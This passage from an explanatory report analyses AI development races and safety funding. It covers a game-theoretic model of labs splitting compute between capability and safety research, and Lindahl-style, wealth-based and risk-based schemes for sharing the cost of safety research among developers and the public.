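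Gan doesn't model a safety-concerned laboratory, but one calculation approximates a case where all three are concerned. If the laboratories still competed for the prize but counted the full danger that their own research created for the industry, they would spend 3.1 percent of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent. Concern could therefore reduce the risk a great deal if every developer shared it, but it achieves much less when only one developer has it.

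### One lab's restraint

Gan's next calculation fixes the research share of one laboratory and lets the other two respond.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In the last row, one laboratory almost stops capability research, and its rivals slow down by less than a third. The result is 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring.

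When one laboratory holds back, its rivals become more likely to win. Whether they slow down in response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is most of what they hope to earn, going even faster adds less relative to what they already expect, so they ease off. But if the prize is small compared with what each laboratory is worth without it, being closer to winning can make speed more attractive.

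When one of *N* laboratories slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times each laboratory's own value. With two laboratories this threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be more than three times that value, and with four, more than eight times. Gan's baseline is exactly at the threshold for three laboratories, so a slight slowdown by one wouldn't change its rivals' behaviour. This makes Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' prediction that competitors will follow a cautious firm more plausible for an industry with two leaders than for one with five.

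### Safety effort without a speed limit

More safety research also makes it less dangerous to go fast, so laboratories may speed up. Suppose every laboratory has to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 percent. By Gan's formulas, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 46 percent if capability research stayed at half of all compute. But the laboratories spend the other 75 percent of their compute on capability research, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit and leaves the chance of catastrophe at 53.6 percent.

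A common rule on speed would have a much larger effect. With safety spending still at 5 percent, it would cut the chance of catastrophe to 5.8 percent. Adding the higher safety share would lower that chance to 4.1 percent.

Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies agreed in September 2026 to internal safety controls and outside audits. The accord doesn't limit speed, so each laboratory in the model has the same hurdle as before. Audits can lower the risk if they lead companies to do more safety research or make that research more productive, but the companies would still race. Making the same commitments legally binding wouldn't change this.

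The model doesn't cover how well the audits work, or whether they could help companies slow down together by revealing how fast each one is moving. The accord doesn't require the companies to publish the audit results.

In Gan's model, how much a laboratory learns about safety each month depends on the share of its compute it spends on safety, not the amount. Doubling a worried developer's compute would therefore advance its capabilities faster but teach it no more about safety, unless it also changed that share. This probably understates what more compute can do for safety research, so the model is better evidence about how fast capabilities advance than about the value of a larger safety budget.

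### The case for backing a worried leader

Supporters of a safety-concerned developer can argue that a comfortable lead lets it spend months on testing and still release first, which a developer level with its rivals can't do. Jensen and colleagues' result for very large subsidies supports this argument.

In Gan's model, a laboratory needs a very large lead before it becomes much more willing to delay. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning. By the same formulas, its hurdle for accepting another month of delay is 7.0 percent instead of 8.3, so it would still race. The hurdle falls to 2.4 percent when its chance of winning reaches 90 percent, but that takes a lead of more than three years, and the entire race lasts only 18 months.

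A worried leader could have more slack than this, because it would use some of its lead for everyone's safety even to its own disadvantage. It could also persuade a rival to leave the race. Jensen and colleagues describe work by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, who found that a leader has an incentive to share some of its technology with a laggard that agrees to drop out, provided the two aren't too close in capability.

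The other main argument is that a large market share helps a developer shape standards. Such a developer can influence what customers expect, regulators can cite its practices as proof that a rule is workable, and it can take part in industry negotiations. The companies that signed the accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators within days.

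Rivals are more likely to copy practices that require little sacrifice. Developers can give an evaluator access without giving up the prize for arriving first, but they give it up if they slow down. A safety-concerned developer's influence over standards is therefore most useful if the standards eventually cover the speed of development, or at least make that speed observable. Gan notes that meetings between competitors may also raise antitrust concerns.

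### The case against

Critics reply that helping one developer go faster makes the others go faster too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a race leaves researchers less time to study AI systems at each level of capability. A race also makes risk evaluations less useful, since a warning that systems have become too dangerous helps only if the developer is willing to stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race between countries would make it harder for them to cooperate on safety research. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, argues that who controls advanced AI may matter less than how the competitors fight for control.

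In Gan's calculations, two racing laboratories spend 11 percent of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. Adding a third laboratory raises these figures to 50 and 75 percent. This assumes that the industry's danger at any given share of compute spent on capability research stays the same when a laboratory joins. If each laboratory instead brought its own fixed danger, each might slow down as others joined, but the total danger still rises in Gan's calculations.

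The usual defence is that the race will happen anyway, so it is better for a careful developer to be in it. This is most convincing when the careful developer replaces a careless one. Customers who switch from C to A have this effect because they move resources to A that C may have been spending on speed. New investment in A, by contrast, takes nothing away from C.

Competition may also weaken a developer's concern for safety. A developer that raises billions of dollars to stay at the frontier has to satisfy its investors, and may hire people who care more about winning than its founders did. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause could be an example. But in Gan's model, laboratories race even when they fully understand the danger, so a developer could remain just as concerned about safety and still act as if it were not.

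Supporters could attach conditions to their help. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer gets cheaper compute in return for committing to a certain level of safety. Without such a commitment, even compute reserved for safety may help the developer move faster. Suppose a developer uses 50 of its 1,000 units of compute, or 5 percent, for safety, and a donor adds 20 units reserved for safety research. If the developer still wants to spend 5 percent of its total on safety, it needs only 51 units. It can use the donated 20 and 31 of its own, and move the other 19 to capability research or customers. If the donor also requires the developer to keep using 50 of its own units for safety, safety research gets all 70, but the donor has to be able to check how the developer uses its compute.

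## What would a fair share of the cost be?

A donor can make its help conditional on a developer's safety spending, but it must still decide how much spending to ask for. One answer is that each actor should pay in proportion to how much it benefits from the public good. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl worked out a scheme of this kind in 1919. *Just Taxation* (1958), an English translation of part of that work, starts with two groups of taxpayers, one well-off and one poor. Everyone within a group pays the same price for public services, and the problem is how to divide the total cost between the groups.

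### Personal prices

Lecture notes from the University of Arizona explain the modern version with an example in which five homeowners hire a firm to spray for insects at $40 a tank. The firm quotes each homeowner a different price per tank and asks how many tanks in total they would want at that price. It then adjusts the prices until all five ask for the same number.

The same procedure works for A, B and C in the example without wealth effects, where their valuations are 60, 30 and 10. An actor with valuation *v* that pays a price *p* for each dollar of safety wants a total of *v*/*p*. If each paid a third of the cost, A would want 180, B 90 and C 30. Raising A's price and lowering C's brings these numbers together. At prices of 60, 30 and 10 cents, all three want a total of 100, and they pay 60, 30 and 10. The prices add up to a dollar, so this total satisfies the Samuelson condition and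 is efficient.

Chan and Dinelli show in *Lindahl pricing, three ways* that matching payments can produce the same result. A and B would add nine dollars for each dollar C contributes, which makes safety good value even for an actor that puts the risk at only 2 percent.

Nouweland (2015) argues in *Lindahl and Equilibrium* that Lindahl's own idea differed slightly from the one that now carries his name, and that it fits better with a scheme in which each person pays a fixed share of the total cost. When every unit costs the same, as it does here, the two schemes give the same payments.

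In 1970 the economist Duncan Foley connected Lindahl's solution to the core, a test of whether any group of actors could do better by leaving and supplying the good from its own resources. By this test, B would do worse alone, since it would still pay 30 but have 30 units of safety instead of 100. But the test assumes that B loses the others' contributions when it leaves. In practice, B could leave and still benefit from whatever A supplied.

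### Who gains and who loses

When each actor decides alone, A pays 60 and the others pay nothing. The table splits the move to Lindahl prices into two steps and shows how much each actor gains or loses, according to its own estimate of the risk.

| Step | A | B | C | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the cost of the existing 60 units | +24.00 | −18.00 | −6.00 | 0 |
| Raise the total from 60 to 100 | +6.65 | +3.32 | +1.11 | +11.08 |
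| Both steps | +30.65 | −14.68 | −4.89 | +11.08 |

The group gains 11, but B and C both lose. The extra safety is worth more to them than their share of its cost, but that gain is smaller than what they now pay toward the safety they used to get free.

Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) use the same two steps in *Lindahl vs. Cournot Nash* to work out who benefits in general. A contributor always gains if its share of the cost doesn't rise, while actors whose share rises may gain or lose. In an example with two countries that have identical preferences, both gain only if each has between four ninths and five ninths of their joint income. A country that cares less about the good is more likely to need a transfer before it will agree.

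Agreement is easier in larger groups, because voluntary supply falls further short of what they need. Suppose there were two actors of each type. The voluntary total would still be 60, but the Lindahl total would be 200, and each actor would pay the same 60, 30 or 10 as before. Each B actor would gain 6 and each C actor 2. Six developers might therefore accept a scheme that three would reject. Buchholz and colleagues prove that adding enough copies of every actor in a group always has this effect in their model, but they also note that very unequal parties can still lose, however many there are.

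### What A would have to pay

With only three actors, A could compensate the other two. B needs at least 14.7 and C at least 4.9, which would leave A with 11 of its gain. After these payments, A would bear about 80 of the total cost of 100, B about 15 and C about 5. A would pay up to 90.6 before it preferred to go back to supplying 60 alone, so any deal that all three accept has A paying between about 80 and 90.6.

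B and C get these terms because they know that A will supply 60 anyway. If they believed that A would otherwise supply nothing, B would expect to pay for 30 units itself, and B and C would both gain from the original Lindahl prices. But A can't credibly threaten to supply nothing, because it cares too much about safety.

*Collective action in an asymmetric world* (Chen and Zeckhauser, 2018) describes the same problem among countries. In its numerical example, one country has four times the population of another, and costs rise steeply as a country does more. The small country's net benefit is 0.347 under voluntary supply but only 0.070 at Lindahl prices, so it would refuse to take part.

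They propose to leave voluntary contributions as they are and apply Lindahl prices only to the increase. For A, B and C, this means skipping the first step in the table. The extra 40 units cost them 24, 12 and 4, so they pay 84, 12 and 4 in total, and everyone gains. If any actor refuses to join, the whole agreement lapses, so each has a reason to sign.

Chen and Zeckhauser concede that relying on the strength of each party's preferences doesn't serve equity. Their proposal also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's valuation. Among AI developers, the proposal would reward a company for having contributed little before negotiations began.

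### What countries pledged in Paris

Chen and Zeckhauser also tested whether countries with more at stake offer disproportionately more. They collected 158 pledges that governments submitted for the 2015 Paris climate conference and estimated how far each pledge would cut carbon emissions below the level expected without it.

Countries with larger national incomes pledged larger cuts per dollar of income, with a correlation of 0.34 across 106 countries. Countries with higher emissions since 1970 also pledged disproportionately more, with a correlation of 0.73. Countries more vulnerable to climate change didn't make larger pledges, and those where more of the rural population lives near sea level pledged slightly less.

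In an analysis of 59 countries that controlled for other differences, the link with national income was weak (0.11 on a different measure of correlation), but the link with past emissions was still strong (0.62). Chen and Zeckhauser suggest that governments may have felt responsible for past emissions or worried about their reputations. If so, the developers that have done the most to advance dangerous capabilities might accept a larger share of the cost even if they think the risk is low. Countries with high emissions may also have had more emissions that they could cut cheaply.

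The test covers pledged cuts, not actual ones. About a third of the pledges contained no usable figure, and Chen and Zeckhauser ranked these below every pledge that did. If small countries left out figures because they lacked the staff to calculate them, this ranking would exaggerate the link with national income. The test also didn't cover the proposal to start from voluntary contributions, which no group of countries has tried.

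### Putting a valuation in money

To use any of these schemes, actors need to express their valuations in dollars. The economist Charles Jones shows how to do this for a whole country in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If *s* is the share of GDP that the country spends on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

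Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. When they set safety rules, American agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a risk of 1 percent and an effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8 percent of its GDP.

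Jones then builds a fuller model in which the danger comes once, after ten years. In the main case, the risk is 1 percent, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent.

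This is far more than 1.8 percent because the fuller model implies an effectiveness of 0.275, about 27 times the figure in the rough calculation. Nobody has measured how much safety a dollar buys, so the recommendation depends heavily on a guess about effectiveness. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

The table shows how the answer changes with the believed risk when everything else stays the same. The last row applies Jones's equation to the more worried of the two developers introduced at the start, whose risk estimate is higher than any Jones considers.

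| Believed risk | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 20% | about 46% |

The amount people want to spend rises much more slowly than the risk they perceive, because each further dollar removes less danger and leaves them with less to live on. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent would want to spend only about three times as much as someone who puts it at 1 percent, even though the perceived risk is twenty times as high. By the same equation, anyone who puts the risk below about 0.24 percent should want to spend nothing.

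Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent and a wide range for the other inputs. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the runs. It was zero in a third of them and at least 1 percent in 65 percent of them. One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, or 30,000 times the 2026 budget of the American safety centre.

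All these figures count only people alive today. When Jones also counts one future generation as large as the present one, the main recommendation rises to 29.5 percent.

Under his method, Lindahl prices would have the awkward result that the public pays nearly all the cost of protecting itself from a danger that companies create. At $10 million a life, a measure that cuts a 1 percent risk by a tenth is worth $10,000 to each American, or about $3.4 trillion to the whole country. The developer that puts the risk at 20 percent and counts only its own $100 billion values the same measure at $2 billion. If everyone paid in proportion to benefit, the public's share would be more than 99.9 percent.

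### When shares follow beliefs

C owes only 10 under Lindahl's scheme because it puts the risk at 2 percent, but C may be wrong. If the risk is really 12 percent, as A believes, safety is worth as much to C as to A, and each of the three should pay 60, for a total of 180. C then pays a sixth of what it should, and everyone is less safe because of its mistake. If C is right, each should pay 10, for a total of 30, and A is spending 60 on a risk it has overestimated sixfold.

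The scheme also punishes C for learning. Suppose the risk is 12 percent and C runs a test that convinces it of this. Its payment rises from 10 to 60, and the total rises from 100 to 150. Even judged by the true risk, C ends up about 26 worse off than if it had never run the test. A company that paid according to its beliefs would have a reason not to look too hard for danger. (It could also just lie, and would pay least by claiming to see no benefit in safety at all, since A and B would still buy 90.)

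Lindahl prices don't depend on who creates the risk, either. If C's models created half of the risk, C would still pay a tenth of the cost.

### Agreeing for conflicting reasons

At Lindahl prices, A, B and C all want 100 units of safety, which seems a good reason to provide that amount. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin doubted that this kind of agreement carries much moral weight. His *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997) criticises the principle that society should prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. He calls unanimity spurious when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it.

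His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, modern neighbour. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to end their old way of life and are eager for that to happen. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but at least one group is wrong about what it will do, so an outside organisation that would pay for it can't use their agreement to justify building it.

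The argument holds even if everyone is rational. Suppose one person thinks an event is 80 percent likely and hopes for it, while another thinks it is 20 percent likely and hopes against it. If a bet produces the first person's preferred outcome when the event happens and the second person's when it doesn't, each expects an 80 percent chance of getting what they want. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident. Two AI developers could likewise agree to reject a speed limit because each expects to win the race.

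The three actors' agreement on 100 units has this flaw too. A wants 100 because it thinks the danger is large, while C thinks the danger is small but wants 100 because it pays only 10 percent of the cost. The flaw affects the shares more than the total. If all three accepted the average estimate of 6.7 percent, they would still want 100 units, but they would pay 33.3 each.

Averaging has its own problems, as another of Mongin's examples shows. Two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, and neither sees the other's ball. Someone asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is odd or even. A person who has drawn a white ball will think it is probably the only one, and say odd. If both say odd, a listener should conclude that both drew white balls and the number is even, but averaging their opinions would still give odd.

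AI companies could easily be in this position. Two developers might each privately find a serious fault in their own model and assume it was a rare accident. Both would then report a low risk, but an outsider who heard about both faults might conclude that such faults are common. Mongin notes that the problem in his example disappears once the two people learn each other's answers. Developers should therefore share their evidence before anyone averages their estimates.

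Mongin argues that an observer can't draw a conclusion in either direction from agreement based on conflicting beliefs, so his argument doesn't show that such a deal is wrong. He also distinguishes what people prefer from what they decide, and allows that a unanimous decision can be legitimate even when the people making it have conflicting reasons. A contract between A, B and C could therefore bind them, but it would be weak evidence that 100 units is the right amount for people outside those companies who share the risk.

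### Wealth, responsibility or a common estimate

Other ways of dividing the cost don't depend on what each actor believes. Suppose A has 10 percent of the three developers' combined wealth, B 30 percent and C 60 percent. Suppose also that A creates 30 percent of the risk, B 20 percent and C 50 percent. The table shows how each principle divides the cost of 100 units. The last two columns show how much C gains or loses compared with voluntary supply, where it gets 60 units free.

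| Principle | A pays | B pays | C pays | C's gain if the risk is 2% | C's gain if it is 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit by own estimate (Lindahl) | 60 | 30 | 10 | −4.9 | +20.6 |
| Lindahl prices for the increase only | 84 | 12 | 4 | +1.1 | +26.6 |
| Ability to pay | 10 | 30 | 60 | −54.9 | −29.4 |
| Risk created | 30 | 20 | 50 | −44.9 | −19.4 |
| Common risk estimate | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | −28.2 | −2.7 |

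C would reject the last three rows even if it came to share A's view of the danger, because it would do better by letting A pay for safety. Only a government that can compel C to pay could impose them. Between countries, where nobody has that power, C would accept only the second row while it still believes the risk is 2 percent.

Ability to pay is the easiest of these principles to apply, because accountants can measure wealth without settling any argument about AI. But under it, a company that builds dangerous systems would pay the same as an equally rich one that doesn't.

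Charging actors for the risk they create fits better with the ordinary idea of responsibility, and it is the only one of these principles that rewards C for slowing down. Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would roughly follow this principle, but A would also pay it on the chips it uses for safety work. Chen and Zeckhauser object to a uniform carbon tax because countries with little interest in the good would see a high cost and a small benefit and stay out. An international GPU tax would face the same objection.

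If all developers use the same estimate, none of them owes less for being less worried, but someone has to choose that estimate. Each developer owes 33.3 if the estimate is 6.7 percent and 60 if it is 12 percent, so developers would argue about who sits on the panel that chooses it rather than about who pays.

Developers that can't agree on an estimate could let their shares depend on later evidence. Suppose C promises to pay another 40 if independent evaluators find a particular dangerous ability in any leading model. If C thinks there is a 5 percent chance of this, it expects the promise to cost 2. If A thinks the chance is 50 percent, it expects to receive 20. They would be signing because they disagree, which is what Mongin warns about, but C's final payment would depend on the evaluators' findings, not on C's earlier beliefs. The evaluators would have to find the ability early enough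 for the money to be useful.
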